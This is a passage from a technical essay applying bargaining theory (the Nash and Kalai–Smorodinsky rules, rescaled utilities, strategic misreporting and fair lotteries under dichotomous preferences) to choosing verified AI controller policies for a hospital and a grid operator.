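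A similar loop, the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, solves the Nash program. The slope of log g is 1/g, so each round weights each party by 1/g, where g is its current gain. The algorithm then finds the best policy for the weighted sum and moves some probability to it. If the storm controller starts by always waiting, the gains are 0.1 and 0.2, so the weights are 10 and 5. Rerouting scores 10 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 7 and waiting scores 10 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, so probability moves to rerouting. When the probability of rerouting reaches x = 1/6, the gains are equal and the two actions tie, so moving more probability would not improve the objective.

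Each round is an ordinary single-objective problem, so developers can use reinforcement learning when the model is too large for value iteration. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) describes such rounds for concave objectives over distributions of policies. But reinforcement learning only estimates the best policy and its score, so the result would still need a proof.

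The parties must also share a world model. If they do, fixed weights on their utilities can describe any point on the Pareto frontier. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that fixed weights are inappropriate when the parties hold different beliefs, because a Pareto-optimal policy then shifts its priorities between them as observations come in.

### When the candidates are a finite list

Neural networks often control systems whose states are too numerous to list. A more realistic process may be to train a few networks, verify each one separately and bargain over the results. This makes the calculation easy. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, note that with a small set of trained policies one can simply evaluate every policy by simulation and choose the best. For P, Q and R, with satisfaction probabilities as utilities, the calculation is:

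| Policy | Gains (hospital, operator) | Product of gains | Smaller share of largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.09, 0.09 | **0.0081** | **90%** |
| R | 0.07, 0.099 | 0.0069 | 78% |
| Q | 0.05, 0.09999 | 0.0050 | 56% |

Both rules select P. If the parties allow lotteries, the Nash solution is still P for certain, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is a 68% chance of P and a 32% chance of R. This lottery gives each party about 93% of its largest gain.

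The classical proofs that single out the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules assume a convex set, which three separate points do not form. Suppose a list contains only two policies, with gains of (0.09, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.09). The parties' positions are interchangeable, so Nash's symmetry condition requires equal gains, but neither policy provides them. The products of the gains also tie, at 0.0009. If a compromise policy with gains of (0.045, 0.045) is added, the Nash rule selects it because its product is higher. If lotteries are allowed, however, the parties would reject the compromise, because a coin toss between the first two policies gives each an expected gain of 0.05.

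Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapt a set of classical axioms to MDPs and prove that, with at least four actions in every state, only the product of the parties' expected rewards, or an increasing function of it, satisfies them all. One axiom requires that any policy ranked between two others be exactly as good as some mixture of those two. Mandal and Gan mix the policies' occupancy measures rather than their action probabilities, because expected reward is not linear in the action probabilities. If one policy steers a vehicle past an obstacle on the left and another steers it past on the right, choosing between them once at the start is safe, but choosing again at every moment or averaging the networks' weights may be unsafe. In the finite-list case, the existing proofs therefore cover only mixtures that draw one policy before deployment. The violation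 probability of such a mixture is at most the weighted average of the policies' certified bounds.

If satisfaction probabilities really are the parties' utilities, the parties have no reason to object to such a draw beforehand, since these utilities already express how they feel about risk, but they may object once they know the result. In the storm example, the operator accepts a 1/6 chance of rerouting, but if the draw selects rerouting, its satisfaction probability is 0.6, and it would prefer the fallback at 0.7. The bargain holds only if the operator cannot withdraw after the draw.

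A limit on risk raises a similar difficulty. If the hospital's limit were 0.02, the lottery between P and R would meet it, with an overall violation probability of about 0.016. But the hospital would have a 32% chance of ending up with R, whose violation probability of 0.03 exceeds the limit. A regulator who has to approve the deployed policy could reasonably reject a lottery like this.

Banning randomisation can rule out the fairest compromise, as in the list with two extreme policies. Restricting the form of a policy can also make it harder to compute. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers parties that discount future rewards at different rates. Even with two parties, it is NP-hard to decide whether a policy that depends only on the current state can reach a given total welfare, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

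### Scoring before or after averaging

The Nash rule multiplies the parties' expected utilities. Multiplying their scores on each trajectory and then taking the expectation can give a different result. Suppose each party's score is the number of months in a year during which its requirement holds, and the fallback gives both parties zero. Under the first policy, the hospital gets 12 good months and the operator gets 2 in half of all years, and the reverse in the other half. Under the second, each party gets 6 good months every year. The first policy has the higher product of expected utilities (49 against 36), but the second has the higher expected product (36 against 24).

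| Policy | Average of the products | Product of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 12, 2 and 2, 12 | 24 | **7 × 7 = 49** |
| Always 6, 6 | **36** | 6 × 6 = 36 |

In reinforcement learning, the average of the trajectory scores is called the expected scalarised return, and the score of the averages is called the scalarised expected return. Kim and colleagues explain that the first generally suits cases where a single run matters most, while the second suits policies that run many times and accumulate rewards. If the network had to get through only one year, the steady policy would look fairer.

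With pass-or-fail requirements, the product on a single trajectory is 1 if both requirements hold and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability that both hold. Taking logarithms on each trajectory is worse, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so any policy with some chance of failing either requirement has an average of minus infinity. The product and the sum of logarithms are interchangeable only after each requirement's results have been averaged over trajectories.

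ARIA's proposed trajectory-scoring function assigns one number to each trajectory, and these scores are then averaged. If the states record everything the score depends on, the expected score is linear in the occupancy measure. Some deterministic policy is then always optimal, so the parties never need a lottery. However, the policy that maximizes the expected score is generally not the Nash solution.

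### Nash welfare in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually call the product of the parties' scores *Nash welfare*. Mandal and Gan study how fast an algorithm can learn to maximise it when the transition probabilities are unknown. They measure regret, the total shortfall from the best possible Nash welfare over all training episodes. For n parties and episodes of H steps, their upper bound on regret grows with H to the power n + 1, and they prove that some exponential growth in n is unavoidable. The bound grows this fast partly because each party's total reward can be as high as H, so the product can be as high as Hⁿ. As a share of that maximum, the upper bound grows only in proportion to n.

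*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies the convex program to text. Each state is an unfinished statement, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and a party's score for a finished statement is the probability that a language model representing its views would write it. The Nash solution is a lottery over finished statements. In a test with 81 possible statements (four steps with three possible tokens each), no group of parties could improve on the Nash lottery by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its own choice. Some groups could improve in this way on a uniform lottery and on the statement with the highest total score.

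The running time is proportional to the number of possible statements, which grows exponentially with statement length. To choose one statement instead of a lottery, Blair and Larson change both the rule and the scale. They search for the statement with the highest log-probability for the party that likes it least.

Kim and colleagues treat Nash welfare as one member of a family of rules that runs from the lowest score to the average score. Slightly different rules sometimes lead to very different policies, so they compute a short list of policies that works reasonably well for the whole family. In a public-health example, three policies were enough to guarantee at least 60% of the best achievable value under every rule in the family.

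Similar objectives appear in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) maximises the product of the parties' expected rewards from a lottery over shared options. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) does the same when each party receives its own option, such as a driver being matched with passengers.

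All these papers multiply scores rather than gains over a fallback, which amounts to assuming that every party would get zero without an agreement. For satisfaction probabilities, this means that every requirement would otherwise be certain to fail, which is seldom true of a system already in operation. In the storm example, the product of the satisfaction probabilities, (0.1 + 0.3x)(0.9 − 0.3x), increases up to x = 1, so maximising it would make the controller always reroute. The operator would refuse, since its satisfaction probability would fall from 0.7 under the fallback to 0.6.

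## How rescaling a score changes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes

Many scores rank policies in the same order as the satisfaction probability. The hospital could use minus the number of violations per thousand runs, or minus the logarithm of its risk, and it would still prefer P to R and R to Q. Some of these changes have no effect on the bargain, while others change which policy wins.

### Changes of zero and unit

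Suppose party A replaces its score a(x) with k·a(x) + c, where k is positive. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. A's gain from option x becomes

[k·a(x) + c] − [k·a(f) + c] = k·[a(x) − a(f)]

The constant c cancels, and every gain becomes k times as large. Every Nash product is then also k times as large, so the same option still has the largest product. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky shares, k appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Both outcomes are therefore the same whether the hospital reports a probability or a percentage, and whether an engineer takes logarithms to base 10 or base e.

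Unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, some bargaining rules depend on the unit in which each party's score is measured. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, imagines the European Union negotiating with a candidate country over the country's tariff t on imports from the Union. The country's score is t, the Union's is 1 − t, and both score zero without an agreement. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both set t at 1/2, and keep it there if the Union's scores are doubled. A rule that gives both parties equal gains raises t from 1/2 to 2/3 after the doubling.

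This invariance also means that neither rule responds when a real change in the facts, rather than a change of units, multiplies all of one side's scores. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, describe two people who divide 50 poker chips, each worth one cent to either of them, and who value money linearly. If a chip becomes worth two cents to the second person only, that person's scores double, but any rule that ignores units must divide the chips as before. Likewise, if the hospital grew until each power cut did ten times as much harm, all its gains would grow tenfold, and neither rule would give it a safer policy.

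### Bending the scale

Rescaling a score with an increasing function that is not a straight line keeps the order of the options but changes the relative sizes of the differences between them. In the standard example, A and B divide a pie, and both get nothing if they disagree. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. If each party's score equals its share, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both split the pie equally.

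Now let A's score be √x. A still wants as much pie as possible, but it is averse to risk: a quarter of the pie for certain is worth as much to it as an even chance of the whole pie or nothing, since √0.25 = 0.5. The Nash rule maximises √x·(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − x)/(2√x) = √x, so 1 − x = 2x and x = 1/3

Each party's largest possible score is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets √x = 1 − x. With y = √x, this is y² + y − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is y = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. A's share is x = y², or about 0.382.

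A has lost a sixth of the pie under the Nash rule and nearly an eighth under Kalai–Smorodinsky, although the pie and A's ranking of the slices have not changed. If B's score is also the square root of its share, the problem is symmetric again and both rules give an equal split.

### The three policies on three scales

The same thing happens to the policies for the electricity network. The first scale in the table below is the satisfaction probability. The second is the base-10 logarithm of the risk reduction, log₁₀(0.1/p), where p is the party's violation probability under the policy and 0.1 is its violation probability under the fallback. A gain of 1 on this scale means a tenfold reduction in risk. A later section explains the reasons for using a scale like this. The third scale is 1 if the policy keeps the party's violation probability within its limit (0.035 for the hospital and 0.006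 for the operator) and 0 otherwise.

| Scale | Policy | Hospital's gain | Operator's gain | Product | Smaller share of largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | P | 0.09 | 0.09 | **0.0081** | **90%** |
| | R | 0.07 | 0.099 | 0.0069 | 78% |
| | Q | 0.05 | 0.09999 | 0.0050 | 56% |
| Logarithm | P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| | R | 0.523 | 2 | 1.046 | **50%** |
| | Q | 0.301 | 4 | **1.204** | 30% |
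| Pass or fail | P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| | R | 1 | 1 | **1** | **100%** |
| | Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Nash rule picks P on the first scale, Q on the second and R on the third. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks P on the first and R on the other two.

The Nash results depend on the ratio of each party's gains under P and Q. Moving from P to Q divides the hospital's gain in probability by 1.8 and multiplies the operator's by only 1.11, so the product of the gains falls. On the logarithmic scale, the same move divides the hospital's gain by 3.3 but multiplies the operator's by 4, so the product rises. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects R on the logarithmic scale because P gives the operator only a quarter of its largest gain and Q gives the hospital only 30% of its largest gain. The pass-or-fail result depends entirely on the limits. If both limits were 0.02, only P would pass both.

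### Who loses when a scale bends

In the pie example, the party with the curved scale did worse. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that this holds more generally. If one party's utility function is replaced by an increasing concave transformation of itself, which makes that party more risk-averse, its opponent does better under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. Their result applies to settings like the pie, where agreements are certain and none is worse than the fallback.

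A version for a finite list of policies takes only a few lines. Let φ be increasing and concave with φ(0) = 0, and let A replace each gain g with φ(g). A straight line from the origin to the graph of φ gets flatter as g grows, so for any two gains g > h > 0,

φ(g)/φ(h) ≤ g/h

The Nash rule compares the ratio of A's gains at two options with the ratio of B's gains. Rescaling A's gains with a concave φ shrinks A's ratio for every option that A prefers to the chosen one. If the product of gains was too small to justify moving to such an option before, it still is afterwards. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a concave φ raises A's share of its largest gain at every intermediate option. A then seems closer to satisfied, and the rule gives more weight to B. A convex φ reverses both effects. The logarithmic scale is convex in the satisfaction probability, so each further tenth of a percentage point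 counts for more as the probability approaches 1.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that the theorem is less robust than its fame suggests. They prove that one party can be more averse than another to every gamble except those that might end in breakdown or a comparably bad agreement, and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent. Under the Nash rule, a party's bargaining strength depends on its attitude to gambles that include bad outcomes.

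The hospital example illustrates their point. Suppose the hospital also dislikes the fallback because nobody maintains the old controller any more, and this adds 0.2 to its gain from any agreement. Its gains in the first scale of the table become 0.29 for P, 0.27 for R and 0.25 for Q. The hospital is still indifferent between R and a coin toss between P and Q, so its preferences over gambles among the three policies haven't changed. But the Nash products are now 0.0261 for P, 0.0267 for R and 0.0250 for Q, so the Nash outcome changes to R, as does the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. An encoding that describes the three policies perfectly can therefore give the wrong answer if it misjudges the fallback.

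Attitudes to risk affect the division of a pie even when the final division involves no risk. Roth's explanation, as Volij and Winter report it, is that the parties face "strategic risk", because neither knows what the other will do and the talks may fail. Volij and Winter object that Nash's model does not include the probability of failure, which leaves its influence on the solution doubtful.

### When caution pays

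The outcomes of policies for AI systems are rarely certain, and even a good policy can turn out worse than the fallback would have. In *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, Roth and Rothblum (1982) extend the theory to agreements that are lotteries. They work out when risk aversion helps a party under the Nash rule, when it hurts and when it makes no difference, assuming the fallback is certain. They explain that a more risk-averse party needs better terms before it will accept an agreement that may leave it worse off than no agreement would.

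The storm example from the previous section has this structure. Rerouting power leaves the operator worse off than the fallback, and the Nash solution was to reroute with probability 1/6. Suppose the operator now counts every loss below the fallback three times over, so that its gain is still 0.2 from waiting but −0.3 instead of −0.1 from rerouting. This scale is a concave transformation of the old one. With x as the probability of rerouting, the Nash rule maximises

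(0.1 + 0.3x) × (0.2 − 0.5x)

and the solution is x = 1/30. The operator's overall satisfaction probability rises from 0.85 to 0.89, and the hospital's falls from 0.15 to 0.11. Here the more cautious party gains.

When both parties like risk, a stronger taste for it may not change the outcome. Volij and Winter give the example of two risk-loving people who bargain over a dollar under expected utility. The Nash solution is to toss a coin for the whole dollar, however much they like risk.

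### Bending outcomes and bending probabilities

A score can curve for two reasons, which have opposite effects on a bargain. A party may value outcomes unevenly, as in the pie example, or it may respond unevenly to probabilities, for instance by giving more weight to a step from 98% to 99% than to one from 50% to 51%. Expected utility allows only the first, while rank-dependent utility, a more general theory, allows both. Suppose the only outcomes are "met", with a utility of 1, and "broken", with a utility of 0. Under rank-dependent utility, a policy with satisfaction probability s then scores w(s), where the weighting function w increases from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. A convex w makes the party pessimistic. With w(s) = s², for example, the party treats a 50% chance as if it were a 25% chance.

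Köbberling and Peters (2003), in *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems*, study both kinds of curvature under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. In a large class of problems, a party benefits if its opponent's utility function becomes more concave but loses if its opponent becomes more pessimistic about probabilities, even though both changes make the opponent more risk averse in the ordinary sense. They explain that a pessimistic opponent may insist on higher probabilities for the outcomes it likes, at the other party's expense. Under the Nash rule, a party may gain or lose when its opponent becomes more pessimistic.

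A pass-or-fail requirement has only two outcomes, so choosing a zero and a unit fixes the whole utility function and leaves no room for curvature. If the hospital cares only whether its requirement holds but still wants a curved score, the curve must describe how it weights probabilities. The logarithmic scale can serve as this weighting function if it has a cap at a very small violation probability, since it would otherwise grow without limit as that probability approaches zero.

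How the parties score a lottery then matters. A lottery that deploys P with probability 40% and Q with probability 60% has an overall violation probability of 0.034 for the hospital and about 0.004 for the operator. Both are higher than under R, which has 0.03 and 0.001.

| Way of scoring the draw | Draw between P and Q (hospital, operator) | R (hospital, operator) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two policies' logarithmic scores | **0.58, 2.80** | 0.52, 2.00 |
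| Take the logarithm of the overall risk | 0.47, 1.40 | **0.52, 2.00** |

The first method treats the logarithmic score as a utility and each policy's risk as an outcome in itself. Both parties then prefer the draw, even though it makes both requirements more likely to fail. This preference is hard to defend if the parties care only about whether their requirements hold. The second method transforms the overall probability nonlinearly, and both parties prefer R. But the set of attainable scores may not be convex under this method, so the classical proofs for the two bargaining rules no longer apply.

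Volij and Winter use a theory that transforms only probabilities, and their results differ even more from those under expected utility. When two risk-averse people divide a dollar, their degree of risk aversion doesn't affect the Nash solution, because their agreement contains no gamble. If both are risk-loving instead, the one who becomes more risk-loving does worse.

A world model may leave some probabilities open, such as those of human behaviour, and then a party's attitude to uncertainty matters as well as its attitude to risk. Driesen, Lombardi and Peters (2016), in *Feasible sets, comparative risk aversion and comparative uncertainty aversion in bargaining*, distinguish the two, modelling uncertainty aversion with beliefs that need not add up like ordinary probabilities. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and other rules under which larger opportunities never harm a party in certain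 ways, a more risk-averse party is good for its opponents and a more uncertainty-averse party is bad for them. They give examples in which both results fail for the Nash rule. Advising a party to be less cautious to get a better deal is therefore safe only if one knows whether its caution is about risk or uncertainty.

### Can a rule ignore every rescaling?

A rule that used only each party's ranking of the options would avoid the trouble that bending a score causes. Such a rule is *ordinally invariant*, meaning that any increasing transformation of a party's score leaves the chosen option unchanged. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no satisfactory rule has this property when two parties bargain over a continuous range of options. As Kıbrıs states the result, the only ordinally invariant rules are those that always favour one particular party and the rule that always selects the fallback.

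The pie shows why. Let a and b be the parties' scores, so that a + b = 1 along the Pareto frontier. Now transform them as follows:

a′ = √a and b′ = 1 − √(1 − b)

On the frontier, 1 − b equals a, so a′ + b′ = √a + 1 − √a = 1. The transformed problem therefore has the same frontier and the same fallback as the original, and a rule that depends only on scores must select the same pair of scores in both. An ordinally invariant rule must also select the same division of the pie, but the transformation changes the scores of an equal division from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.71, 0.29). A rule can meet both requirements only at the points that the transformation leaves unchanged, which are (0, 0), where there is no agreement, (1, 0), where A gets everything, and (0, 1), where B gets everything.

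With three parties, this trick no longer works, and a reasonable ordinal rule exists. Kıbrıs describes one that Martin Shubik published in 1982 and that probably goes back to his work with Shapley. The rule starts from the fallback scores and gives each party a new score, chosen so that the result lies on the Pareto frontier whenever any one party keeps its old score and the other two get their new ones. The new scores become the starting point for the next round, and the process repeats until the scores settle.

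When three parties divide a pie and the fallback is zero, the first round gives each party 1/2, since two halves make a whole pie. These shares add up to more than the pie, but the next round gives 1/4 each, the one after that 3/8, and the sequence approaches 1/3. Each step depends only on which combinations of levels are on the frontier, so a party whose score is the square root of its share still gets a third of the pie. Later work by Zvi Safra and Dov Samet extends the construction to more than three parties.

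Shapley's result also allows ordinal rules, which use only rankings, on finite lists like P, Q and R. A later section covers these rules. With two parties and a continuous range of policies, however, someone has to choose a scale or let one party dictate the outcome.

### Reporting a false scale

Since the scale affects the result, each party has a reason to report the scale that benefits it most. A verifier can check the violation probabilities, and everyone knows the hospital prefers fewer outages, but nobody can determine the curvature of the hospital's score from a proof.

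In the electricity example, suppose both parties in fact care about probabilities linearly, and each may report either the linear or the logarithmic scale.

| Hospital reports | Operator reports | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | P | P |
| Logarithmic | Linear | P | P |
| Linear | Logarithmic | Q | Q |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | Q | R |

Under the Nash rule, the operator can get its favourite policy by reporting the logarithmic scale, and the hospital cannot prevent this. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the hospital can move the choice back from Q to R by also reporting the logarithmic scale. If the operator reports honestly, it gets P, its least preferred of the three policies, under both rules.

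Economists call this a distortion game. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) analyses one in which two parties divide several goods. Each submits a tie-breaking rule and an increasing, concave utility function, which need not be its true one. A bargaining rule then uses the submitted functions to choose a division. Dishonest reports can still lead to a reasonable division. For a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, Sobel shows that the game's equilibria include the divisions that would result if both parties had equal incomes and traded at competitive prices according to their true utilities.

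When the parties divide a single good such as the pie, they can misreport only the curvature of their scores. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that each party's best strategy under the Nash rule, whatever the other does, is to report the least concave function allowed. If the rules admit only concave functions, both parties report a straight line and each gets half. The party whose true score is √x thus gets a sixth of the pie more than it would have by reporting honestly. If the electricity parties could report only concave functions of the satisfaction probability, they couldn't use the logarithmic scale. Both would do best to report the linear one, and P would win. The outcome would then depend on which scales were permitted, regardless of the parties' true attitudes to risk.

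The outcome depends heavily on the restriction to concave reports. Gómez (2003) removes this restriction in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* and assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything if the reported scores do not form a convex set. His example reduces to dividing a pie between someone with a score of √x and someone with a linear score. The first person gets 1/3 if reports are honest and 1/2 if reports must be concave. With unrestricted reports, any share between 1/4 and 1/2 can be an equilibrium. Whoever can commit to a report first can pick the equilibrium, so the advantage comes from speed and credibility rather than attitudes to risk.

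A controller that serves both parties also differs from goods they divide, because both parties are subject to the same policy. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) extends the analysis to public goods, which everyone shares and helps pay for. Good equilibria still exist, but even with only two parties, reporting linear utilities no longer guarantees one unless the parties' true preferences meet an extra condition.

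A party may not always benefit from understating its caution. In a strategic model of bargaining, Osborne found that a party may want to appear more risk-averse than it is, contrary to the results for Nash's rule. The direction in which a party misreports its caution depends on how the parties negotiate, so an auditor cannot correct every report in the same direction.

### What standard gambles can check

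The usual way to measure a utility is with a *standard gamble*. An interviewer asks the hospital to compare getting R for certain with a draw that gives P with probability q and the fallback otherwise, and varies q until the hospital is indifferent. If P scores 1 and the fallback scores 0, that q is the hospital's score for R. When the best option in the draw is the party's favourite, these scores are the shares that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses. The Nash rule can use them too, because they differ from any other version of the same utility only in zero and unit.

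| Scale | Hospital's answer for R | Hospital's answer for Q | Operator's answer for R | Operator's answer for P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 78% | 56% | 99% | 90% |
| Logarithmic | 52% | 30% | 50% | 25% |

The two scales imply very different answers, so a few questions are enough to tell them apart. Further questions can check whether the answers are consistent. A hospital that answers 78% and 56% should be indifferent between R and a 50–50 draw between P and Q. One that answers 52% and 30% should be indifferent when the draw gives P a probability of about 32%. Any other reply means the hospital made a mistake, invented its answers carelessly or does not follow expected utility.

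But an operator can lie and still pass every such test if it chooses the logarithmic scale for tactical reasons and calculates all its answers from that scale, because the answers will be consistent. An interviewer could encourage honesty by carrying out one of the gambles, chosen at random, but that might mean deploying the old controller, with its 10% risk of an outage, just to learn how the hospital values it.

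Standard gambles also can't detect probability weighting when a requirement is either met or broken. A gamble that gives P with probability q and the fallback otherwise meets the requirement with probability 0.9 + 0.09q, which equals R's 0.97 when q is about 78%. A hospital that multiplies the probabilities correctly will give that answer whatever its weighting function, because equal probabilities have equal weights. Its answer will therefore match that of a party with a linear scale, even if it cares intensely about the last fraction of a percent. Asking how much it would pay for each reduction in risk could reveal the difference, but the answers would also depend on how it values money, and it could misreport them just as easily.

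## Bargaining when each requirement is simply met or not met

With limits of 0.035 for the hospital and 0.006 for the operator, the hospital approves P and rejects Q, and the operator does the opposite. Both approve R, which is why both bargaining rules chose it on the pass-or-fail scale. Now suppose R is not available.

Economists call preferences with only two levels *dichotomous*. A party scores 1 for a policy it approves and 0 for one it rejects. The fallback exceeds both limits, so it scores 0 for both parties, and each party's gain equals its score. The Nash product of a single policy is then 1 if every party approves it and 0 if any party rejects it. P scores (1, 0) and Q scores (0, 1), so both products are 0 and the policies tie under the Nash rule. With a hundred parties, a policy that one party rejects would tie with a policy that all hundred reject. P and Q also tie under the Kalai–Smorodinsky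 rule, because the smaller share is 0 for both policies.

A party that already approves the fallback can't gain anything on this scale, so the product never rises above zero. The rest of this section assumes that every party rejects the fallback and approves at least one policy.

### Choosing a lottery

Allowing lotteries makes the bargaining problem usable again. If the parties draw P with probability x and Q otherwise, the hospital's expected score is x and the operator's is 1 − x. The product x(1 − x) is largest at x = 1/2, so the Nash solution is to choose between P and Q with a fair coin toss.

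Averaging the scores this way is legitimate if the parties follow expected utility. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003) point out in *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences* that the probability of a good outcome is then the natural utility for someone who divides outcomes only into good and bad. The same argument justified satisfaction probabilities earlier, but the outcome is now whether the parties deploy a policy that the hospital approves, rather than whether the power failed.

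*Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) compares rules for choosing such lotteries for any number of parties. A party's utility is the total probability of the policies it approves. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the utilities, and the Nash rule maximises their product. The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest utility, then the second lowest, and so on. Since every party's utility can range from 0 to 1, the egalitarian rule corresponds to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule here.

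The three rules disagree even when three parties approve only policy a and two approve only policy b. Here x is the probability of a.

| Rule | What it maximises | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x | 1 |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of x and 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Nash | x³(1 − x)² | 3/5 |

For the Nash rule, setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives 3/x = 2/(1 − x), so x = 3/5. Aziz and colleagues prove more generally that if the parties form separate camps with no approved policy in common, the Nash rule gives each camp a probability equal to its share of the parties. Within a camp, the rule divides that probability as if the other camps did not exist.

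Moulin (2024), in *Fair Mixing and participatory democracy*, finds a "fatal flaw" in each of the other two rules. The utilitarian rule can ignore minorities entirely, and the egalitarian rule gives a thousand parties with identical preferences no more weight than one. I would expect the second flaw to matter less for safety requirements if none of them came from public consultations. Whether a hospital with three sites counts as one party or three may be an administrative accident, yet under the Nash rule it would change the probability of P from 1/2 to 3/4.

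### Guarantees for individuals and groups

Aziz and colleagues state what a fair lottery owes to each party and group. With n parties in total and a group of s of them:

- *Individual fair share*: every party's utility is at least 1/n.
- *Unanimous fair share*: if the members of a group approve exactly the same policies, each has a utility of at least s/n.
- *Average fair share*: if there is at least one policy that all members of a group approve, their average utility is at least s/n.
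- *Core fair share*: no group can take its share s/n of the probability, assign it to policies of its own choice, and make some member better off and none worse off, even if the members get nothing from the remaining probability.

When three parties favor a and two favor b, unanimous fair share alone determines the split. It requires at least 3/5 for a and at least 2/5 for b, and these minimums add up to 1.

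Under a fourth rule, the conditional utilitarian rule, each party assigns its 1/n share of the probability to whichever of its approved policies has the most approvals overall, dividing the share equally if there is a tie. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandt, Brandl and colleagues, 2021) compares this rule with the utilitarian and Nash rules in an example with four policies and five parties. The parties approve {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {b, d}, respectively. The table adds the egalitarian rule to the comparison.

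| Rule | Lottery | Utility of the party approving only a | Utility of the two approving a and one other | Utility of the two approving b and one other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | a 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional utilitarian | a 60%, b 20%, c 10%, d 10% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Nash | a 60%, b 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Egalitarian | a 50%, b 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The conditional utilitarian lottery is Pareto inefficient, because drawing a with probability 70% and b with probability 30% would raise the first party's utility to 0.7 and leave everyone else's unchanged. It also violates average fair share, since the two parties that approve b have an average utility of 0.3 instead of the 2/5 they are due. The egalitarian lottery violates average fair share too, because the three parties that approve a have an average utility of 0.5 instead of 3/5.

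The next table gives the general results. A rule is *efficient* if its lottery is always Pareto-optimal, and *strategyproof* if no party can raise its own utility by misreporting which policies it approves.

| Rule | Efficient | Strategyproof | Individual fair share | Unanimous fair share | Average and core fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Egalitarian | yes | no | yes | no | no |
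| Conditional utilitarian | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nash | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

Only the Nash rule meets every fairness condition in the table, but it gives parties a reason to lie.

### Reporting false approvals

A verifier can prove that a policy keeps the operator's risk below 0.006, but not that 0.006 is the limit the operator really needs. An operator that reports a different limit changes which policies it appears to approve.

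Bogomolnaia and colleagues showed that, with enough parties and policies, no efficient, strategyproof rule that treats all parties alike and all policies alike can guarantee individual fair share. They conjectured that such a rule could not even guarantee every party a utility above zero. Brandt and colleagues proved the conjecture for six or more parties and four or more policies, without assuming equal treatment. Their proof uses 386 different sets of approvals, and they found it with a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical formulas.

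With equal treatment, five parties are enough. Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2023) give a two-step proof in later slides with the same title. If the last party in the example above approves a and b instead of b and d, the five parties' approval sets are {a}, {a, c}, {a, d}, {b, c} and {a, b}.

1. Swapping the names of b and c leaves this list of approvals unchanged, so b and c must have equal probabilities. These cannot be zero, or the party that approves b and c would get nothing. So c has some probability, and the last party's utility is below 1.
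2. Suppose the last party falsely reports b and d. The approvals are then those of the original example, where c and d are interchangeable and must have equal probabilities. If these were positive, moving c's probability to a and d's to b would help the party that approves only a and hurt nobody. An efficient rule therefore gives c and d no probability. It always draws a or b, and the last party truly approves both.

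Under the Nash rule, honesty gives the last party a utility of about 0.87 in this example, and the lie raises it to 1.

In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) measure how much a party can gain by lying. Under the Nash rule, a party can at most double its utility, and no rule that satisfies average fair share has a smaller maximum gain. Under the egalitarian rule, the largest possible factor grows in proportion to the number of options. In their simulations, some party could gain by lying in almost every case under both rules, but the gains under the Nash rule were never substantial. Doubling is still a large gain if it raises one party's chance of an acceptable controller from 40% to 80% at another party's expense.

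Under the egalitarian rule, parties gain nothing by lying if the organisers can exclude them from options they claimed to reject, as a club can keep members out of a class they said they could not attend. A hospital cannot opt out of the controller that runs its electricity network, so this remedy is of little use here.

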